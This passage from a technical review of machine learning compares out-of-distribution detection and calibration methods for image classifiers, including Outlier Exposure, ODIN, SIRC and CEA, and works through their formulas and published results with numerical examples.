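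| Objectosphere | 98.3% | 98.3% | 85.1% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Additional class | 98.4% | 97.8% | 84.5% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

On CIFAR, all three outlier methods help a great deal. The additional class does as well as the two methods that shrink outlier features, so most of the gain must come from the outlier images rather than from changing feature magnitude.

On P2 and P3, Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere still improve softmax confidence but make the maximum logit worse. The effect is clearest on P2, where the maximum logit's performance drops 2.7 points with Outlier Exposure but rises 1.4 with the additional class, so the same outlier images can help or harm this score depending on the loss.

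Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the result to magnitude collapse. If an outlier closely resembles a known class, the two activate many of the same features, so a loss that shortens the outlier's vector also shortens the vectors of the known class. On P3, they found that the features of known classes moved towards zero and overlapped with those of outliers and unknowns.

They looked for the effect in individual classes by comparing each known class's average magnitude with the share of its images that the system accepted and classified correctly. On P3, magnitude explained up to 38% of the variation between classes after Outlier Exposure or Objectosphere training. On P1, where the outliers looked different, most training methods showed some relationship, but magnitude often explained less than 10% of the variation.

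The link alone doesn't prove harm. Magnitude explained up to 80% of the variation on CIFAR, where these methods still worked very well. Those tests also have only four known classes, and the regressions combine results from several detection scores for each class, so the data points aren't independent.

A smaller experiment illustrates the mechanism, with handwritten digits as the known classes, the letters a to m as outliers, and the letters n to z as unknowns. A handwritten "l" or "i" can look like a 1, and a "g" or "q" like a 9. Depending on the detection score, the system accepted and correctly classified 94.1% to 97.6% of the 1s after ordinary training, but only 65.7% to 86.6% after Outlier Exposure and 58.1% to 88.7% after Objectosphere.

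The rates for the digit 9 instead rose, from between 89.5% and 91.9% after ordinary training to between 94.2% and 97.2% after Outlier Exposure, although its features had also moved towards zero. Using an additional class avoids the collapse, but the rate for the digit 1 still fell to 67.0% with one of the scores. Some of the decline therefore comes from training a network to separate nearly identical shapes, whatever the loss.

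Losses in overall accuracy on ImageNet were small. On P3, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.6% with Outlier Exposure and to 84.9% with Objectosphere, and on P2 it rose slightly with both. Losses were much larger on a measure that counts both correct classifications and correct rejections at a single threshold chosen on validation data. On P2, Outlier Exposure lowered this measure from 78.8% to 71.0% for the maximum logit.

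Magnitude collapse may not explain all of that drop. With softmax confidence, the additional class did even worse on the same measure, falling from 76.4% to 65.2%, although its AUROC improved and its features didn't collapse. A threshold that works for the outlier classes seen in training may be too lenient for new ones.

### What the additional class adds

The additional class did best with scores that use feature magnitude in other ways. One such score, GHOST, divides the largest logit by a measure of how far the features are from those typical of the predicted class. To measure detection and classification together, van den Bergh and colleagues plotted the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. With GHOST, the additional class raised the area under this curve from 77.1% to 78.2% on P1, from 69.1% to 72.2% on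 P2 and from 78.8% to 79.6% on P3.

Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere did worse with such scores. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature magnitude plus one. Its AUROC on P3 was 88.7% after ordinary training, 89.5% with the additional class, 86.8% with Outlier Exposure and 86.3% with Objectosphere. A score fitted to the feature magnitudes of an ordinary network can perform worse when training changes those magnitudes.

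The additional class doesn't improve every measure. At the fixed threshold on P2, GHOST scored 79.0% with it and 80.0% without it. But van den Bergh and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they repeated P2 with a Swin-B transformer, so the pattern isn't limited to ResNet-50.

Even with the additional class, the outliers' features still had lower magnitude on average than those of the known classes. Networks can therefore produce low-magnitude features on unfamiliar images without a loss that encourages them, and such a loss can do harm when outliers and known classes share features.

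None of these comparisons measured calibration. Outlier Exposure's calibration test, discussed later, uses a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Tighter clusters and CenterLoss

CenterLoss changes the features without training on outliers. It penalises the distance between each feature vector and its class centre, which pulls the vectors of a class together in both length and direction. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested it in a modified ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over house numbers, selected CIFAR-100 classes and random noise was 93.66% with CenterLoss and 94.83% without it. Accuracy was slightly higher with CenterLoss, at 93.4% compared with 93.1%.

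The comparison used one training run with CenterLoss and one without. Five runs with CenterLoss had average AUROCs between 92.1% and 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. A difference of 1.17 points between two single runs could easily be chance, although the run without CenterLoss had a higher average AUROC than all five. Several runs without CenterLoss would show whether the difference is real.

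Ray suggests two explanations: tight clusters leave less room between classes for recognising unfamiliar images, and they make the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance unreliable. The first explanation fits poorly with his measurement that CenterLoss tripled the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them. He did not test the two explanations separately.

The result is also weak evidence about feature magnitude. Ray's detector scales the features to length 1 before computing distances, then combines the distances with the entropy of the softmax probabilities. It learned to combine them from examples of noise and house numbers, two of the three kinds of image in the test. If CenterLoss does harm this detector, it more likely does so by changing the directions of the features than by changing their lengths.

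CenterLoss's effect on calibration remains unknown because Ray gives no ECE for the network without it. The five networks with CenterLoss had an average ECE of 3.55%. His ordinary ResNet-18 had an ECE of 2.2%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, but it can't serve as the control because it differed in architecture and training and was only 87% accurate.

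## Studies that test both tasks together

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to test whether better calibration also improves detection. It changes only one number in a trained network, so any change in AUROC must come from the temperature. In OpenOOD v1.5, it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, compared calibration and OOD detection in a side experiment. Most of their datasets are tables, such as the vital signs of intensive-care patients. They made OOD inputs by multiplying one entry of an in-distribution record by a large number, and they also tested a network trained on one hospital database on patients from another. They report that temperature scaling, a calibration method, improved the AUROC of OOD detection by at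 most 1% in all their experiments.

Temperature scaling could hardly have changed the results on the tabular tasks, because four of the five have only two classes, and with two classes no temperature can change the order of the inputs by confidence. In these four tasks, the networks predict whether a patient will die in hospital (in two databases), whether an eye scan shows signs of diabetic retinopathy, and whether a wine is red or white. On one of the intensive-care databases, the AUROCs at three sizes of multiplier were 47.9%, 30.6% and 13.2%, both with and without temperature scaling.

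Their image experiments have ten or more classes and are more informative. These are the results for a ResNet-32, before and after temperature scaling:

| Training data | ECE | AUROC, other image collections | AUROC, one input value multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.38% / 0.31% | 98.3% / 94.8% | 52.5% / 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.47% / 1.28% | 88.4% / 88.3% | 88.0% / 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.33% / 4.39% | 75.0% / 75.5% | 29.0% / 34.1% |

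The claim of at most 1% doesn't fit these figures, which include gains of about five points and a loss of 3.5. The changes in AUROC also don't follow the changes in ECE. The CIFAR-100 network had by far the largest calibration error to correct, but its detection of real images improved by only half a point.

The AUROC changed most for detecting digits that Azizmalayeri and colleagues had altered to increase the network's loss, falling from 59.7% to 6.0%. Rounding may explain this. If most altered and unaltered digits had a confidence of exactly 1 before scaling, the ties would have kept the AUROC near 50%. A higher temperature breaks such ties, and the drop would then mean that the altered digits had larger logit gaps than the unaltered ones.

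### Training for calibration

Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, changed the training instead. They added a calibration penalty to the loss of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. If r_i is the confidence of prediction i, and c_i is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, the basic form of the penalty is the square root of

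(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) κ(r_i, r_j)

The function κ is largest for two predictions with the same confidence and shrinks as their confidences move apart. Take five predictions at a confidence of 0.8. Each right one contributes a difference of 0.2 and each wrong one contributes −0.8, so four right and one wrong cancel exactly and the penalty is zero. (Huang and colleagues used a weighted version that treats right and wrong predictions separately.)

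The penalty reduced ECE by more than 20% in an ordinary network and by 50% in a Bayesian one, which learns a distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of 20 networks drawn from it.

For detection, they used photographs from Tiny-ImageNet and measured how far the confidence values of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap:

detection probability = ½ (1 + ½ ∫ |p_ID(r) − p_OOD(r)| dr)

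This is the best possible success rate for telling familiar from unfamiliar images by confidence alone, when half the images are unfamiliar. Suppose 80% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones have a confidence above 0.9, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. Labeling images above 0.9 as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar is then right 70% of the time, and the formula also gives 0.7. Because the measure allows any decision rule, it would also give a high score to a network that was consistently more confident about unfamiliar images.

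Strengthening the penalty reduced ECE but did not reliably improve detection. This mismatch was clearest in the Bayesian network. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty acts only on familiar data. For example, it can make predictions with 80% confidence correct 80% of the time for images of cats and dogs without affecting the network's confidence on an image of an aeroplane.

Detection improved sharply only when they also trained the network to give outlier images equal probabilities for all classes, as Outlier Exposure does. The detection probability rose to nearly 100%, but this is weak evidence of how well the network detects new kinds of images, because the training and test outliers came from the same source. They split a collection of 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet images into 6,000 for training and 4,000 for testing.

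At a given detection probability, the calibration penalty improved ECE but lowered accuracy. To reduce this tradeoff, Huang and colleagues added a small selector network that declines inputs when the prediction's confidence is likely to be wrong. It can accept a low-confidence prediction, such as one at 55%, if similar predictions are right 55% of the time.

With the selector, the network trained for both goals beat the one trained only with outliers on accuracy, ECE and detection, but only when the selector declined more than half of the familiar images. Any accuracy gain over a network that answers everything is partly due to the selector choosing which images to answer.

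*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) reports the same experiment again, so it adds no independent evidence about the trade-off, but it does report how much computation the method needs. Each of the 20 networks needs 0.34 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 0.30 billion for the ordinary network. The Bayesian prediction therefore takes about 23 times as much computation as the ordinary network, whereas softmax confidence and feature magnitude add almost none.

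### A temperature chosen for detection

One can also choose the temperature for detection and ignore calibration. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, did this with their method ODIN, which works as follows:

1. Divide the logits by a large temperature, such as 1,000, and compute the softmax confidence.
2. Shift every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises this confidence.
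3. Run the altered image through the network and use its confidence, at the same temperature, as the detection score.

The second step helps because the same small shift tends to raise the confidence of familiar images more.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN lowered the FPR95 on cropped Tiny-ImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet, it fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. The improvement nearly vanished when the unfamiliar classes were close to the familiar ones. With a DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. T and ε were also chosen using 1,000 images from each OOD collection, which a real user wouldn't have, although the choice of tuning images reportedly seemed not to matter.

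The high temperature helps for a reason that involves the spread of the logits. Let U₁ be the average lead of the largest logit over the others, and U₂ the average squared lead. At high temperatures, softmax confidence ranks inputs approximately by

U₁ − U₂ / (2T)

Familiar images tend to have a larger U₁, which raises the model's confidence. But among images with the same U₁, familiar ones tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers confidence. A photograph of a dog, for example, gets a fairly high logit for cat and a very low one for truck, so its leads are unequal. An unfamiliar photograph more often gets similar logits for every class except the predicted one.

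In a three-class network, an input with leads of 2 and 10 has the same average lead, 6, as an input with leads of 6 and 6. At T = 10, their confidences are 0.457 and 0.477, and the first is lower because one rival class is only 2 behind. At T = 1,000, both confidences are 0.3347. Above a temperature of about 100, the penalty from U₂ is so small that further increases made little difference in the ODIN experiments. At those temperatures, the ranking is close to that of LogitGap, which is the average lead.

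ODIN's score is useless as a probability. In the LogitGap study, the average lead was 9.14 for CIFAR-10 images and 4.67 for house numbers. At T = 1,000, leads of this size give confidences of 10.08% and 10.04%. A detector can still rank images by these confidences, but the DenseNet was right on about 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so its ECE at this temperature would be about 85%.

The damage is limited to the ODIN score, because the same network can report its probabilities at another temperature. Fitting a curve that converts ODIN scores into probabilities, as with feature magnitude, would also repair the ECE but probably not the refinement. Many classification errors involve a second class with a logit close to the top one, and a ranking by the top logit's average lead over the others gives that class little weight. At T = 1,000, logits of (12, 11.9, 0) get a higher confidence than (3, 0, 0),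 although the first prediction is nearly a tie between two classes.

### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In many applications, the user has to make one decision: whether to act on the classifier's answer. A wrong answer about a familiar image and any answer about an unfamiliar one are both mistakes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, build their evaluation on this decision. The user accepts a prediction if its score is at least t. An accepted prediction costs nothing if it is right, β if the input is familiar but the answer is wrong, and 1 − β if the input is unfamiliar. The selective risk is the average cost of the accepted predictions:

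R(t) = (total cost of accepted predictions) / (number of accepted predictions)

Coverage is the share of inputs that the user accepts. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and plotting the risk at each coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. A good score keeps this curve low, so the user can accept many predictions with few mistakes.

Suppose a test contains four familiar images with right answers (R), two with wrong answers (W) and two unfamiliar images (U). Two scores rank them from most to least trustworthy as follows:

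- Score A: R R R R U W W U
- Score B: R R W R W R U U

Score B is a perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 100%, while score A reaches only 83%. If we count both kinds of mistake equally, the share of mistakes among the accepted predictions is:

| Predictions accepted | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Score B | 0% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 50% |

Score A has lower or equal risk compared with score B at every coverage. Averaged over all eight possible cut-offs, the risk is 18% for A and 28% for B. Score B does worse because it ranks wrong answers among the right ones, which the usual OOD benchmark doesn't penalise.

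Weighting the errors differently can reverse this result. If accepting an unfamiliar input is nine times as harmful as an ordinary error (β = 0.1), the risk after accepting five inputs is 0.18 for score A and 0.04 for score B. Such weights might be reasonable for a classifier that could label an unfamiliar mushroom as edible.

Xia and Bouganis compared softmax confidence with the energy score on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist as the OOD data. The energy score was the better OOD detector, but its advantage disappeared when they compared the OOD images only with familiar images that the network had classified correctly. The advantage had come from giving misclassified familiar images higher scores, closer to those of correctly classified ones. The energy score was therefore worse than softmax confidence at rejecting both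 misclassified and OOD images.

Softmax confidence, by contrast, gave unfamiliar images scores that overlapped mainly with those of familiar images the network misclassified. This overlap counts as a failure of OOD detection, but a user who wants correct answers should reject both kinds of image.

The training loss helps explain this result, because cross-entropy trains the softmax probabilities to approximate the chance of each class given the image. They should therefore be a good guide to whether an answer on a familiar image is right. The energy score, the maximum logit and scores based only on features all measure something else. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, softmax-based scores were the best at separating right from wrong answers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found the same for both of their networks, and softmax confidence also did slightly better in the test by Wang and colleagues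 that rewarded correct, accepted predictions.

Neither kind of score is always better. Which one is better depends on how heavily each type of error counts, what kind of unfamiliar data appears and how common it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar images, and its threshold accepts 80% of the right answers, 30% of the wrong ones and 20% of unfamiliar images. If one image in ten is unfamiliar, 7% of the accepted predictions are mistakes. If half the images are unfamiliar, 24% are. A user can choose β but usually knows little about the mix of images that will arrive.

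### Using feature magnitude only when it is low

Xia and Bouganis's own method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts from softmax confidence and corrects it with a second score. The second score can be the L1 feature magnitude. (They also tried the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features, with a minus sign.) They expected L1 magnitude to help with unfamiliar images but not with errors on familiar ones, because it doesn't involve the class weights. With softmax confidence S₁ and second score S₂, the combined score is

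C = −(1 − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The first factor, 1 − S₁, measures the network's uncertainty about its answer. The second factor amplifies this uncertainty when the feature magnitude is low. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a more trustworthy answer.

The two parameters need only familiar data. If S₂ has mean μ and standard deviation σ on these data, then a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an input's magnitude exceeds the average. With these settings, the second factor simplifies to 1 + exp(−(z + 3)):

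| Feature magnitude | Doubt multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 1.14 |
| 2 below | 1.37 |
| 3 below | 2.00 |
| 5 below | 8.39 |

The multiplier is therefore close to 1 for most familiar images, so SIRC ranks them almost as softmax confidence does. Only unusually small feature magnitudes change the score much.

Suppose that familiar images have an average L1 magnitude of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and consider two inputs:

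- Input 1 has a confidence of 0.90 and a magnitude of 100. Its score is −0.10 × 1.05 = −0.105.
- Input 2 has a confidence of 0.95 and a magnitude of 60. Its score is −0.05 × 3.72 = −0.186.

Softmax confidence ranks the second input higher, but SIRC ranks the first higher because the second's feature magnitude of 60 is four standard deviations below the average. SIRC's ranking is better if the first input is a correctly classified familiar image and the second is unfamiliar.

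Under the same formula, a long feature vector does not raise the score. An image near a class boundary, with a confidence of 0.55 and a magnitude of 120, scores −0.453, below both of the first two inputs. Multiplying confidence by magnitude would give those inputs 90 and 57 and this image 66, ranking it above input 2. GradNorm multiplies the two signals in roughly this way, and Garg and Wang's combined score is the logarithm of a weighted product. Such scores may improve OOD detection but make errors on familiar images harder to spot.

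A weighted sum has a similar problem, because a weight on magnitude large enough to reject many unfamiliar images also changes the ranking of familiar ones. SIRC reduces the influence of magnitude once magnitude is in the normal range.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with several convolutional networks and nine OOD collections, including ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos and random noise. They report that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax confidence on the combined task, while existing OOD detectors did not. A later extension uses several secondary scores together, because no single score tested helped on every OOD collection.

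This is better evidence for feature magnitude than a high AUROC alone, because the magnitude has to add information that softmax confidence lacks. It also suggests that the magnitude has a modest role, since SIRC isn't designed to improve the detection of ordinary errors and can make it slightly worse.

The formula also limits how much magnitude can offset high confidence. L1 magnitude can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can't exceed 1 + exp(μ/σ − 3), which is about 1,100 in the example. If the standard deviation were 25 instead of 10, the maximum would be 3.7. An unfamiliar image with a confidence of 0.9999 would then score at least −0.0004 and would pass almost any threshold. If the confidence rounds to exactly 1, the doubt is zero and magnitude has no effect.

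### When large activations are the warning

SIRC relies on unfamiliar inputs having smaller features. If they don't, as in many of the pretrained models in *Mahalanobis++*, the multiplier stays near 1 and SIRC effectively uses softmax confidence alone. This is safe when softmax confidence is reliable, but an unfamiliar input with very large features can have a confidence close to 1, as Hein and colleagues proved for scaled inputs.

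This failure occurs in the tabular experiments of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who multiplied one entry of an intensive-care record to make it out-of-distribution. The AUROC of a ResNet's softmax confidence fell from 47.9% when they multiplied the entry by 10 to 13.2% when they multiplied it by 1,000. At 1,000, the ResNet was usually more confident on altered records than on unaltered ones.

Their remedy treats large activations as a sign of unfamiliarity. It sets a threshold τ slightly above nearly all the activations that occur on familiar data and measures only the excess:

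CEA = ‖max(h − τ, 0)‖

The norm is L2, and the maximum applies to each activation separately. With τ = 5, the feature vector (3, 4) has a CEA of zero. Multiplying that vector by ten gives (30, 40), which has an excess of (25, 35) and a CEA of about 43. The method adds a multiple of CEA to the detector's existing novelty score, so a large CEA makes the detector more likely to flag the input as out-of-distribution.

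CEA raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 13.2% to 93.6% for records multiplied by 1,000. It helped little with ordinary unfamiliar images, where AUROC rose from 88.4% to 88.7% for a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 and from 75.0% to 75.1% for one trained on CIFAR-100. CEA is therefore mainly useful for detecting extreme inputs, such as a laboratory value in the wrong unit.

CEA and SIRC use feature magnitude in opposite directions, but both leave it out of the score over most of the normal range. CEA should therefore preserve most of the ranking by softmax confidence on familiar data, although Azizmalayeri and colleagues didn't test how well it detects misclassifications. They choose the weight on CEA so that its average contribution on held-out familiar data equals the average size of the original score. That contribution comes entirely from the few familiar inputs with extreme activations,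 so those inputs receive heavy penalties. Neither paper tests a detector that penalises both unusually small and unusually large features.

### One probability for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

None of these combined scores is a probability. A user who wants one number to cover both kinds of mistake needs the chance that the input is familiar *and* the answer is right. It is the product of two chances:

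P(right) = P(familiar) · P(right, if familiar)

Ordinary calibration concerns only the second factor. The first depends on the input's signals and on the mix of data. If α is the share of familiar inputs, the odds that an input is familiar are

(α / (1 − α)) · (how common its signals are among familiar inputs / how common they are among unfamiliar inputs)

For example, suppose an image has a calibrated confidence of 0.9, and its combination of confidence and feature magnitude is three times as common among unfamiliar images as among familiar ones. If 90% of all images are familiar, the odds that this one is familiar are 9 × 1/3 = 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The chance of a right answer is then 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. If only half of all images are familiar, that chance drops to about 0.23.

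Outlier Exposure's calibration test counts every OOD input as an error. This makes it stricter than ordinary ECE, because high confidence on an unfamiliar class also counts against the network. But a good result holds only for a similar mix of familiar and unfamiliar data, since the correct probability for the same image changes with α.

The formula can produce a single final number from two different signals. Softmax confidence can supply the second factor, and feature magnitude or another feature-based score can help estimate the first. If softmax confidence must supply both, a familiar image and an unfamiliar image with the same large logit gaps will get the same probability.

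Whether to combine the two factors or keep them separate depends on what happens after a rejection. Xia and Bouganis argue that confusing ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones may do no harm, because the user should reject both. This holds if the user does nothing more with a rejected input. But a doctor might respond to a blurred scan by taking another, which won't help if the patient has a disease that the classifier wasn't trained to recognize.

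Separate scores can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, for example, fits Gaussian distributions to the feature vectors, and a low density can indicate an unfamiliar input, as it did in Pearce and colleagues' tests. But density can't replace softmax confidence on familiar data, because a digit halfway between 1 and 7 may have a high-density feature vector even when both labels are equally likely.

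Huang and colleagues trained a system for both tasks. Its selector uses the softmax confidence and four measures of how unusual the feature vector is: a density estimate, the distance to nearby training features and two other outlier scores. Their best combined result therefore depends on several signals. ELogitNorm also doesn't use a single signal for both tasks if its calibration and detection results use differently scaled logits.

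The combined decision also addresses part of Li and colleagues' objection that OOD detectors answer the wrong question. In one of their cases, networks are uncertain about familiar photographs that contain several objects. If the network names the wrong object, rejecting the photograph is correct, so low confidence isn't a failure. If it names the right one, the rejection reduces coverage but causes no error.

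Their other examples remain a problem. A detector based on softmax confidence accepts the striped textures, and SIRC could reject them only if their features were unusually small. When dogs have the same features as cats, no combination of the two signals can tell them apart, so the network would have to learn different features.
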